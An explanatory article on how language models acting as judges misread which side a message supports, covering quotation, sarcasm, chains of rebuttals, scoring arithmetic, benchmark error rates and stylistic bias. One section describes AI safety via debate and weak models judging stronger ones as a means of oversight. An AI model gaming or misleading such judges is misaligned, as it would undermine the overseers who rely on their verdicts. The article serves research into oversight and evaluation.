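# How AI judges misread which side an argument supports

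## What it means to misread which side an argument supports

Misreading which side an argument supports means taking a text that backs one position in a dispute as backing the opposite position, or none at all. People make this mistake with sarcasm, quotations and long threads of replies to replies. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make it too. Developers now use these models to judge debates, moderate forums and summarize disputes, all of which depend on working out who is arguing for what.

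In an invented example, a town council has proposed closing Mill Street to cars on Saturdays, and two residents, Nora and Karl, argue about it on a local forum. Karl writes that the closure will ruin the shops because their customers drive. Nora answers, "Sure, nothing sells bread like a row of idling vans." Karl then quotes a sentence she posted the week before and responds to it: "'The closure will make Mill Street a place people want to visit.' Visit how? There'll be nowhere to park." Nora replies that the car park behind the library is two minutes away and half empty on Saturdays. Karl writes, "They're shutting that car park in June, so it won't help anyone."

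Nora is for closing the street and Karl is against it. Researchers call the position a text takes its stance, and the claim, policy, person or answer the position is about its target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gave stance detection its common form, which is to decide from a text whether its writer is in favor of a given target, against it, or neither. The text need not name the target. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, and a reader can infer a stance against Donald Trump. A text can therefore take a stance toward several targets at once. Karl's last message opposes Nora's point about the library and, through it, the closure. His side is his position on the main question, whether to close the street.

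Stance differs from tone. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), sounds negative but supports the policy. Stance also differs from private belief. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat stance as a public statement, which may or may not match the attitude behind it. Specialists can also misread which side a statement supports. To show that tone and stance can differ, Bhattacharya and colleagues give two sentences, one expressing sadness that Hillary Clinton lost the presidential race and one expressing happiness that Trump won it, and describe both as favorable to Clinton, though the second plainly isn't.

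### The steps of a reading

For every message in the Mill Street exchange, a judge has to work out who wrote it, whether the words are the writer's own, whether the writer means them, what they support or attack, how that bears on the main question, and which label stands for the resulting side.

If the judge wrongly attributes the message about the library car park to Karl, he seems to concede that parking is no problem, and Nora seems never to have answered him. Knowing the speaker also helps with messages that reveal little on their own. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Chinese platform Weibo, where the target was disgust toward "super male" babies, boys born with an extra Y chromosome. One user's final remark was that humans are just herd animals. The same user had earlier called it unfair to brand such children as bad,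 so the remark counts as opposing the disgust. The researchers' own model did not take the earlier message into account and labeled the remark "favor".

Karl's second message opens with a sentence praising the closure, and a judge that takes it as his own view will count him as a supporter. Philosophers of language distinguish using words to assert something from mentioning them, which means only quoting or discussing them. Quotation marks help show the difference, but Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that informal writing online often lacks them. Human labels do not always reflect this distinction. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to mark a tweet as supporting the target if it only repeated someone else's favorable stance, such as in a quotation or retweet, and gave no other clue to the tweeter's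 own stance. In such cases, a model can match the reference label by treating a quoted opinion as the quoter's own.

A judge can misread Nora's line about bread in a different way. Taken literally, the line means that the vans bring in trade, which would be a reason to keep the cars. She means the opposite, so a judge that misses the sarcasm counts her as agreeing with Karl.

A judge can also mistake what a message is aimed at. In "it won't help anyone", "it" refers to the library car park. A judge that takes "it" to mean the closure will still place Karl correctly, by luck. A judge that connects the message to Karl's own complaint about parking will have him arguing against himself. Similar errors occur in argument mining, a research field that extracts arguments from text and maps which ones support or attack each other. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description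 Logics* (2026), nearly 18% of the attacks found by a model given a plain prompt were by speakers on their own arguments. Some of these may be correct, since people do sometimes correct themselves, but the researchers identify several as clear misclassifications and blame a reliance on surface wording. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) also lists matching arguments to specific claims as a difficulty shared by the models tested.

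A judge that knows what Karl's last message attacks must still work out how that attack affects the proposal. Karl's complaint about parking counts against the closure. Nora answers it by pointing to the car park, which helps the closure. Karl then rebuts her answer with his news about June, which hurts the closure again. In a simple chain like this, each attack flips the side, so an argument an odd number of attacks away from the proposal opposes it and an argument an even number away supports it. A judge that misses one link reads Karl's last message as help for Nora. This rule gives an argument's effect on the proposal, which may differ from what the speaker wants. A supporter of the closure could also mention, out of honesty, that the car park is about to shut.

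The last step at which a judge can go wrong is choosing the label. If the council's form asks whether Mill Street should *stay open* to cars on Saturdays, Karl is in favor, but a judge who understands him perfectly might still write "against". Anyone who sees only the label can't tell this slip from a failure to understand him. Mohammad and colleagues also warn that the correct label depends on the target. In their example, a tweet that supports the legalization of abortion should be labeled "against" when the target is the pro-life movement.

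### Reversals, missed stances and their scores

A judge can misread an argument's side in two ways. In a side reversal, the judge reads support as opposition or opposition as support. In a missed stance, the judge labels a text neutral although it takes a side, as it would if it decided that Nora's line about bread was only a joke. The exchange contains three messages against the closure and two in favor. Missing the stance of the bread line changes the tally to three against and one in favor. Reversing it changes the tally to four against and one in favor, because a reversal removes an argument from one side and adds it to the other.

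The neutral label covers several kinds of text. Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators to distinguish tweets that showed a neutral author from tweets that gave no clue, but merged the two groups after finding that fewer than 1% of tweets belonged to the first. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, also label texts neutral when they are too ambiguous to classify. A judge can also err by finding a side in a text that takes none. When Li and colleagues sorted the errors of five systems, they counted confusions of favor with against separately from confusions that involved neutral. This was useful because one system confused favor with against over ten times as often as another.

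Most studies instead report one or two summary scores. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. Macro-F1 starts from a separate score for each label, computed from the true positives (TP, texts that have the label and received it), the false positives (FP, texts that received it wrongly) and the false negatives (FN, texts that should have received it and did not):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

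The macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. In an invented example, two classifiers label 100 forum messages, of which 70 are against a proposal, 20 are in favor and 10 are neutral.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 messages against | 66 right, 4 called favor | 66 right, 4 called neutral |
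| 20 messages in favor | 8 right, 12 called against | 8 right, 12 called neutral |
| 10 neutral messages | 8 right, 2 called against | 8 right, 2 called against |
| F1 for against / favor / neutral | 88.0 / 50.0 / 88.9 | 95.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Macro-F1 | 75.6 | 66.6 |
| Side reversals | 16 | 0 |
| Missed stances | 0 | 16 |

For classifier A, the label "favor" has 8 true positives, 4 false positives and 12 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 16/32, or 50. The macro-F1 is lower than the accuracy because the classifier finds fewer than half of the supporters, who are too small a group to affect accuracy much. Classifier B never puts anyone on the wrong side, yet it gets the lower macro-F1 because its 16 missed stances count as false positives for the small neutral class. Neither accuracy nor macro-F1 can therefore replace a count of reversals.

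The name is also ambiguous. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) identifies two formulas that share it. One averages the labels' F1 scores, as described above. The other averages precision (the share of a label's assignments that are right) and recall (the share of its true members that the classifier finds) separately over the labels, then combines the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

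### Judges, debates and verdicts

An AI judge is a language model that reads competing arguments or answers and gives a verdict. Its output may be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference for one candidate or a written rationale, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Such judges matter for AI safety because of debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

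Their own example shows how much of the judge's work is figuring out which side each message supports. Asked where someone should go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. His reply doesn't mention Bali and supports it only by answering Alice's objection, just as Karl's last message works against the closure without mentioning it.

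The original debate proposal had a human judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, instead used language models weaker than the debaters as judges, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half, so the comparison shows what an opponent adds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But consultancy is deliberately harsh, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder version that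 does not force anyone to defend a falsehood. Results for debate vary with the judge, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

A verdict depends on how a judge weighs arguments as well as how it reads them. A judge may place all five Mill Street messages correctly and still show poor judgment, without misreading anything, by giving too much weight to Karl's prediction about the shops, for which he offers no figures. The verdict alone also doesn't show whether a judge misread. Suppose the question is whose point about parking stands unanswered at the end, and the right answer is Karl's. A judge that mistakenly credited the library message to Karl could still give that answer, because it would believe Nora never spoke about parking. Another judge could follow every turn but dismiss the news about June because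 Karl cites no source, and wrongly choose Nora.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges are often right for poor reasons. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models repeatedly choose between two answers, one of which contained a planted error. Another model then checked whether the reason given for a correct choice identified the error. On a hard subset, the reason did so 44.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its choice, and the planted errors concerned facts, logic and overstated or omitted qualifications, not sides in a dispute, but the method would still work for debates. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies a similar rule to citations of outdated documents, crediting the judge only if it names the document and gives as its reason that a newer one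 has replaced it. Debate experiments usually score only the final choice, and a wrong choice does not show whether the judge misread which side an argument supported or weighed the arguments badly.

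## How often language models mistake support for opposition

In a test published in October 2026, five AI systems judged 2,584 messages from Chinese online conversations. The most accurate system put 1.4% of the messages on the wrong side, and the least accurate put 17.9% there. Such error rates depend on which texts a test contains and how people labeled them. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, which are public collections of texts with reference labels.

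### Three benchmarks and their labels

For *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, a competition, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) collected 4,870 English tweets about six targets: atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, the legalization of abortion, and the claim that climate change is a real concern. The organizers searched for hashtags that hint at a side, such as #HillNo, and deleted them so that systems had to rely on the rest of the tweet. At least eight crowd workers judged each tweet from its text alone, and the organizers kept only tweets on which at least 60% of the workers agreed. This removed many of the tweets that people find hard, so error rates are probably lower on this dataset than on ordinary posts.

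The test set for the first five targets, without Trump, has 1,249 tweets, of which 57% are against their target, 24% are in favor and 18% are neither. Because the labels are so uneven, a program that ignored the text and always chose the more common side for each target scored 65.2 on the competition's scale, which averages the F1 scores for favor and against. The winning team scored 67.8. Its system scored 72.5 on tweets that gave an opinion about the target itself and 44.5 on tweets about something else, where it had to infer the stance.

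*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) uses many more targets than six. Its dataset, VAST, pairs readers' comments from a *New York Times* debate section with 5,634 topics, and much of its test set covers topics absent from the training data. The same comment can support one topic and oppose another. For example, one reader asks why customers should have to help out restaurant and bar owners, and wants the staff to get a living wage. The comment's reference label is "pro" for the topic of a living wage and "con" for restaurant owners.

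Three crowd workers labeled each pair, and the majority label was used. They agreed 75% of the time, which corresponds to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The workers produced only 350 neutral examples, so Allaway and McKeown made most of the neutral class automatically by attaching comments to unrelated topics. For example, a comment praising medical websites appears with the topic "home schoolers". Such a mismatch is easier to spot than a comment that discusses a topic without taking a side, so a high score on VAST's neutral class is weak evidence that a model can recognize the second kind.

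The third benchmark, ZS-CSD, consists of conversations from the Chinese platform Weibo, and a system has to label the last message in each. Ding and colleagues assembled 17,063 such records with 280 targets, of which 113 are noun phrases and 167 are claims. Three experts chose the targets. At least two of five annotators labeled each message with the whole conversation in view, and a panel of experts settled disagreements. Agreement was much higher than for VAST, at 0.83 on a similar scale.

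One of the claims is that parents should check their children's homework. One user calls it shameless to make parents do the teacher's job. A second user also begins "How shameless!" but accuses the first of having a child and expecting the teacher to raise it. The second user supports the claim, but Ding and colleagues' own model labeled the message "against", which they attribute to the model's reliance on emotional cues. When they sorted 300 of the model's errors into overlapping categories, 61% involved failing to account for the earlier exchange between users, 48% misunderstanding the target, 29% reading too much into weak clues and 21% missing sarcasm.

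All three benchmarks tell the system what the target is, but a forum moderator or a summarizer often has to work that out first. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the targets in Weibo posts themselves. GPT-4o scored 54 out of 100 on a composite measure of how well its targets matched the reference targets, and the best specially trained model scored 67. In practice, mistakes about the target come on top of the errors that the benchmarks measure.

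### Reversals in online conversations

When Ding and colleagues published the ZS-CSD benchmark in 2025, the best model they tried reached a macro-F1 of only 43.8. In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested five models on the benchmark's full test set of 2,584 records: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, two cheaper general-purpose models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash), and Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects an answer from a fixed list of options. They gave each model definitions of the three labels but no worked examples.

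| System | Side reversals | Errors involving neutral | Wrong side, when text and label both took one | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 (1.4%) | 620 (24.0%) | 2.3% | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 (3.9%) | 609 (23.6%) | 7.0% | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 (10.6%) | 803 (31.1%) | 26.5% | 56.9 |
| Jev | 373 (14.4%) | 702 (27.2%) | 27.1% | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 (17.9%) | 711 (27.5%) | 35.3% | 53.2 |

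The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of all 2,584 records. They understate how often models reverse a message's side, because neutral messages have no side to reverse. The fourth column leaves neutral messages out. Li and colleagues do not report its figures, but they can be calculated from the F1 scores and error counts, which together determine the number of correct labels. GPT-5.6 made 336 errors involving the label "favor" and had an F1 of 82.7 for it, which implies 803 correct "favor" labels. The same calculation gives 686 correct "against" labels. GPT-5.6 therefore assigned a side to 1,524 messages that had one, and chose the wrong side for 35 of them. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the wrong side more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

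The column also shows that DeepSeek and Jev were wrong at nearly the same rate when they chose a side. DeepSeek made about a hundred fewer reversals mainly because it labeled more of these messages neutral.

Systems differ much less in how often they make errors involving the neutral label than in how often they make reversals. The worst system made about a third more neutral errors than the best, but 13 times as many reversals as GPT-5.6. The stronger models are good at telling support from opposition, but they are not much better than the weaker ones at telling whether a message takes a side.

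These errors include both missed stances and neutral messages that a system wrongly assigned to a side. The published table combines the two, but the same arithmetic sets limits on each. DeepSeek labeled 742 neutral messages correctly, so the test set contains at least that many. GPT-5.6 labeled only 440 correctly, so it must have assigned a side to at least 302 neutral messages, which leaves at most 318 missed stances. GPT-5.6's counts also imply that the test set has at most 1,060 neutral messages, so most of DeepSeek's 803 errors, at least 485, were missed stances.

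On VAST's single comments, the same five systems had similar macro-F1 scores, between 73.8 and 78.1, and Jev came within 0.2 points of GPT-5.6. On the Weibo conversations, those two were 15 points apart. A developer who chose a model by its VAST score could not have foreseen that gap. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev has trouble following who is replying to what. But the two benchmarks also differ in language, so the conversation format may not explain the whole gap.

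Li and colleagues also broke down the macro-F1 scores by type of target and by number of turns in the conversation.

| System | Noun phrase | Claim | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 |
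| Jev | 63.5 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.8 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 57.9 |

Every system scored between 6 and 12 points lower when the target was a claim. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because claims can contain their own negations and conditions. Conversation length had no consistent effect. GPT-5.6 scored more than 11 points lower on the longest conversations in the table than on the shortest, while Qwen3.8-Flash scored more than 6 points higher. Longer conversations contain more to keep track of, but also more clues to what each person thinks. Because the breakdown uses macro-F1, it doesn't show whether reversals in particular become more common in longer conversations.

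The study has several limits. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning in all four general-purpose models, which might do better if they could work through a conversation before answering. The researchers also sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 records at a time and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, while the other systems saw one record per request. They told both models to treat each record independently, but neighboring records could still have affected their answers for better or worse. The test set covers only 45 targets, and a few disputable reference labels would make a large difference to a count as low as 35. Stronger models have since appeared, so the figures for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 do not show the best that current AI can do.

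The weaker models' results still matter because those models are much cheaper. The whole test cost $3.92 with GPT-5.6 and $5.56 with Claude Sonnet 5, but between $0.08 and $0.18 with the other three. A platform that has to classify millions of posts has an obvious financial reason to use the cheaper kind of model, even though it makes the most reversals.

### How errors change as texts get harder

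A model that cannot work out a text's stance still has to label it, and different models default to different labels. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) studied how this default changes with the difficulty of the text. Their Stance Inference Complexity Index rates each pairing of a text and a target on seven dimensions, from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The table illustrates the index with invented scores for Nora's reply in the Mill Street dispute, "Sure, nothing sells bread like a row of idling vans", with the Saturday closure as the target.

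| Dimension | What makes the score high | Nora's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | The text does not name the target | 3 |
| Scope alignment | The text is mainly about something else | 1 |
| Pragmatic implicitness | The text expresses its stance indirectly | 4 |
| Knowledge requirement | The reader needs background facts | 1 |
| Context dependence | The reader needs the earlier conversation | 3 |
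| Label ambiguity | People could defend different labels | 1 |
| Polarity–stance gap | The tone does not match the stance | 4 |

The index combines the average of the seven scores with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × (mean score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

Nora's scores add up to 17, so their mean is 2.43 and the index is 0.65 × 0.607 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.74. The second term is included because one severe obstacle can stop a reader from understanding a text even if everything else is easy. A text with a single 4 and six zeros scores 0.44. Niu and Zhang set the boundaries between easy, intermediate and hard texts at 0.45 and 0.70, so Nora's reply counts as hard.

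GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores in the study, and no human checked them. Two other models rated a sample of 200 texts and largely agreed with it, though models may make the same mistakes. The index predicts accuracy on groups of texts much better than whether a model will get a particular text right, where the correlation is only −0.24. On SemEval and VAST texts that take a side, accuracy was 76% for easy texts, 61% for intermediate ones and 32% for hard ones.

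The type of error also changed. On SemEval tweets with an index between 0.3 and 0.4, GPT-4o-mini answered "against" 81% of the time. "Against" is the most common label in that benchmark, but Niu and Zhang compared the answers with the reference labels and found that the model overused it. Each tweet wrongly labeled "against" was either supportive or neutral. Accuracy fell to 42% between 0.4 and 0.5, rose to 57% in the next group and fell to about 38% above 0.7. The model answered "neutral" more often on harder tweets, with 55% of its answers neutral between 0.7 and 0.8 and 75% above 0.8. In the hardest group, it labeled 68 of 87 opposing tweets neutral.

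GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, overused "against" much less, peaking at 51%. But it answered "neutral" to 84% of the tweets between 0.7 and 0.8, even more often than GPT-4o-mini. That answer is sometimes correct. In VAST, 250 of the 288 hardest examples are neutral, which is unsurprising given how Allaway and McKeown built the neutral class.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may not have the same defaults. In the Weibo test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still used the neutral label too often, while GPT-5.6 frequently assigned a side to messages that took none. Niu and Zhang's pattern is mainly a warning that a model's errors can lean one way on easy texts and another way on hard ones. If supporters of a proposal tend to write plainly and opponents tend to be ironic, such a model could miscount one side more than the other.

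### Attempts to fix the hardest cases

Niu and Zhang tried to improve results on the hardest SemEval tweets by changing the prompt or adding information. They list 15 methods, but one is the baseline, a plain prompt, and they excluded another because its output could not be parsed. None of the results they report for the other 13 beats the plain prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest tweets |
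|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.3% |
| Majority vote over repeated answers | 58.3% |
| Looking up Wikipedia | 57.8% |
| Breaking down the target | 55.1% |
| Instructions matched to the type of difficulty | 52.9% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 50.8% |
| Showing examples of similar difficulty | 49.2% |
| Showing general examples | 47.1% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 47.1% |
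| Debate between assigned cultural camps | 31.0% |

The set contains only 187 tweets, so the half-point loss from Wikipedia amounts to one tweet. The larger losses are harder to dismiss. In the worst case, the debate between cultural camps, the model answered "favor" 105 times, although only five of the tweets were in favor. A program that always answered "neutral" would score only about 7 points below the baseline, because roughly half of these tweets appear to be neutral.

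The figure of 187 conflicts with another table in the paper, whose groups above 0.70 contain 235 and 64 tweets, or 299 in total. The two numbers probably come from different pools, since the groups in that table add up to 1,667 tweets, more than the 1,249 in the SemEval test set, and an appendix mentions a pool of 2,899 items. Accuracy also differs, at about 38% for the 299 tweets and 58.3% for the 187. The shift from "against" to "neutral" therefore seems to have been measured on a different sample from the one used to test the fixes, so the drop in accuracy on one sample should not be subtracted from results on the other.

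Most of the fixes changed how often the model took a side without making it better at picking the right one. In one trial, a prompt told the model to check whether the text was really about the target. The model then answered "neutral" in 142 of 154 cases, although fewer than half were neutral. A shift like this can still raise an overall score if it offsets the model's usual bias. Sending about a quarter of the pool of 2,899 texts to specialized prompts raised overall macro-F1 from 59.2 to 63.0, even though two of those prompts did worse than the ordinary one on the difficult texts they were meant for. Niu and Zhang conclude that many hard cases depend on missing information that no prompt can supply, such as the conversation a tweet belonged to. That is plausible for isolated tweets, but they tested older models, so their results don't show how much a modern reasoning model could recover.

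### Stereotypes about writers

How a person writes can also affect which side a model assigns to them. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5. They grouped posts by reading difficulty, using a standard formula based on sentence and word length, and separately by whether a classifier identified the dialect as African American or standard American English. The prompt allowed only "favor" or "against", so a wrong answer was a side reversal unless the model answered something else.

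The study's main measure compares posts with the same true stance. Among posts that oppose marijuana, for instance, it is the share of simply written posts that a model correctly labels "against" minus the share for the other posts. Zero means style made no difference. Mistral's result was as low as −0.4, which means it was about 40 percentage points less likely to label opposition correctly when the post was simply written. Most of the models associated simple writing with support for marijuana and complex writing with opposition.

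Whether models read complex posts as support or opposition varied by model and topic. Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to read complex posts as favorable to Barack Obama, while Falcon did the reverse. GPT-3.5 and Llama too often read complex posts as opposing gay rights. The models showed little such bias on abortion. Averaged over all topics, the difference due to complexity ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon, whose accuracy was close to chance.

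Dialect mattered less, and Dubreuil and colleagues describe its effects as very small. Their abstract highlights an association between African American English and opposition to Trump, but in the detailed results this association is weak and appears for only one model, FLAN-T5. Their balanced samples were small, with 339 posts per dialect and between 160 and 262 per level of complexity.

The comparison is also weak because simple and complex posts differ in content as well as style, and a short, simple post may give fewer clues to its author's stance. To isolate style, researchers would have to rewrite the same argument in several ways. Allaway and McKeown came closer in 2020, when they replaced emotional words in VAST comments with near-synonyms of the opposite tone. When the replacements made the wording more positive, the F1 score for opposing comments fell from 0.75 to 0.71 with a model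 based on BERT, an early language model. The change is modest, and some of the replacements distorted the text, but it suggests a bias towards reading positive words as support. Only 41% of the original opposing comments contained more negative than positive words, so tone is a poor guide to opposition.

### Finding likely errors for human review

If a model will misread some texts whatever the prompt, a developer can instead try to guess which labels are wrong and have people check those first. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, use a second language model for this. The second model, Llama 3.3 70B, sees the text and the target but not the label that the first model chose. It rates the evidence for each possible label from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct). The risk that the chosen label is wrong is then

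risk = strongest evidence for any other label − evidence for the chosen label

The risk ranges from −3 to 3, and reviewers start with the highest values. Suppose a classifier has labeled Nora's line about bread "against". If the second model detects the irony, it might rate the evidence at 2 for favor, 1 for against and 1 for neutral. The risk is then 2 − 1 = 1, which puts the line fairly high on the list. If the second model also interprets the line literally, it might give 3 to against and 0 to the others. The risk is then −3, which puts the error among the predictions that seem safest.

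Sabbaghan and Caragea tested the method on 5,206 texts from four English benchmarks, including SemEval, with predictions from three mid-sized open models. On average, the 20% of predictions that the method ranked riskiest contained 41% of all errors. Ranking predictions by the first model's own uncertainty found about 37%, so the gain was small. This simpler method ranked errors better on tweets about COVID-19.

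One of the four benchmarks, P-Stance, consists of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. It has no neutral label, so every error on it is a side reversal. On this benchmark, Sabbaghan and Caragea's method was better at ranking errors above correct predictions than all 13 alternatives in the main comparison, for each of the three models. Given a random error and a random correct prediction, the method ranked the error higher between 73% and 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

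The ranking was worse when the second model could see the first model's label. This held in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, with an average drop of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact formula may matter less. In a separate comparison, using just the probability that the second model assigned to the chosen label worked about equally well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking a second model at all. The method ranks predictions but does not correct them, and the study did not test whether human reviewers would correct the errors.

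## Sarcasm and irony

A sarcastic writer states a view they reject and counts on readers to notice. Irony is the broader term for wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal one, and sarcasm is irony that criticizes or mocks, though many researchers use the two words interchangeably. Taken literally, Nora's line "Sure, nothing sells bread like a row of idling vans" praises traffic. That clashes with what people know about exhaust fumes and bakeries, and with the conversation, because she is answering Karl, who said that the shops need drivers. A reader who notices the clash concludes that Nora means the opposite, is mocking Karl's argument, and therefore supports the closure.

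To tell which side a sarcastic message supports, a reader has to work out whom it mocks. *Laughing at you or with you* (Ghosh, Shrivastava and Muresan, 2021) gives an example from an online debate about evolution. One person writes that no informed creationist today would deny natural selection. Another replies that Darwin proposed it over a century and a half ago, and asks what took the creationists so long. The reply is sarcastic, but it agrees with the message before it. A judge that treated every sarcastic reply as disagreement would put this one on the wrong side.

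### Two opposite errors

A judge can take a sarcastic message literally or read sarcasm into a sincere one. Suppose a baker on Mill Street posts, "Nothing sells my bread like the delivery vans outside." He means it, because the drivers buy breakfast from him. A judge that has learned to recognize sarcasm in lines like Nora's may read his post as sarcastic too, and count him as a supporter of the closure when he opposes it.

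Ding and colleagues published an example of the literal error from ZS-CSD, their benchmark of Weibo conversations. The conversation is about the claim that parents should ask their older child's opinion before having a second. One user says that reproductive rights belong to the parents and that a child's thoughts are too immature to matter. Another replies that they should then just keep having children, ignore the first one, and leave it to take care of them when it is in its twenties. The reply mocks the parents' indifference, so it supports the claim. The researchers' own small model, trained for the task, treated the reply as agreement with the first user and labeled it "against".

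Ding and colleagues also give an example of a model reading too much into a message. In a conversation about "super male" babies, a user asks why a couple would choose to have one. Another replies that some people love their children whether or not they are healthy, and mentions a study in which such a baby sends signals from the womb that make its mother's love "grow infinitely". The stance target is disgust toward these babies. Ding and colleagues consider the reply neutral because it only offers an explanation, while their model labeled it as opposing the disgust. But the line about infinite love could also be a joke at the parents' expense, and a reader who took it that way would choose "favor", so people could defend any of the three labels.

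A model can miss deadpan sarcasm, which carries no outward sign of mockery, or see it in a sincere text. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types and lists the most common mistake for each under several prompting methods. When models misclassified deadpan sarcasm, they usually labelled it sincere, and when they mistook a sincere text for sarcasm, they usually labelled it deadpan. Making a model more alert to deadpan sarcasm is therefore likely to help it catch more sarcasm but also to make it misread more sincere texts.

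### Inferring irony from common opinion

When a message contains no obvious sign of sarcasm, a model can still assess whether anyone would seriously say it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, describe a system that shows both the value and the danger of this shortcut. It gives a language model a tweet, a target and a possible label. The model writes three explanations of why the label might be right, checks whether the label is reasonable, and then changes nouns in the tweet until the label would fit.

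In one of two cases that Huang and colleagues work through, the writer of a tweet says that the government will pour "wonderful elements" such as industrial waste and fuel debris into rivers and seas, which will save officials the cost of cleaning staff. The writer claims to support this along with "my fish friends". The proposed label for the tweet's stance on sewage discharge is "favor". The model detected the exaggeration and rejected the label. To make "favor" fit, it rewrote the tweet so that the government carefully managed the waste. Huang and colleagues explain that the model detected the irony quickly because people widely regard environmental protection as just, so it treated the writer as sharing that view.

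The model got the other case wrong. A tweet predicts that Trump will win because no official understands business as well as he does, says that they are all waiting for him to bring them endless wealth, and adds that Harris will never be the first "business president". Huang and colleagues think that the writer is mocking Trump without supporting Harris, and give the correct label as "neutral". The model labeled the tweet as supporting Trump. Huang and colleagues blame this on too much reliance on common sense, because the model treated anyone who did not support one candidate as a supporter of the other.

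They also credit the model with detecting the sarcasm about Trump, but the answers they print do not support this. When asked whether the label "favor" was reasonable, the model objected that good businesspeople do not always make good politicians and that the tweet was unfair to Harris. It was judging whether the opinion was sensible, when the task was to decide whether the writer held it. The reference label, "neutral", is also doubtful. If the tweet does mock Trump, and Trump is the target, "against" seems a better label.

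What most people believe is evidence about what a stranger means. If nearly everyone opposes dumping sewage in rivers, a message praising it is more likely to be a joke than one condemning it. But people who sincerely hold an unpopular view use the same words as people who mock it. In an invented example, 100 residents comment on the Mill Street closure. Of these, 90 support it and 10 oppose it, but 10 of the supporters sarcastically pretend to oppose it. The table compares a judge that takes every message literally with one that assumes nobody could seriously oppose the closure.

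| | Counted in favor | Counted against | Who ends up on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 90 | 10 | Nobody |
| Judge that takes everything literally | 80 | 20 | 10 of 90 supporters |
| Judge that treats unpopular views as jokes | 100 | 0 | All 10 opponents |

Both judges are right about 90 of the 100 messages, but the literal judge counts twice as much opposition as there is, and the judge that relies on common opinion counts none. Opponents cannot correct the second judge's count by posting more often, because it will classify each new message as sarcasm too. It would do even worse on a forum for opponents of the closure, where most anti-closure messages would be sincere.

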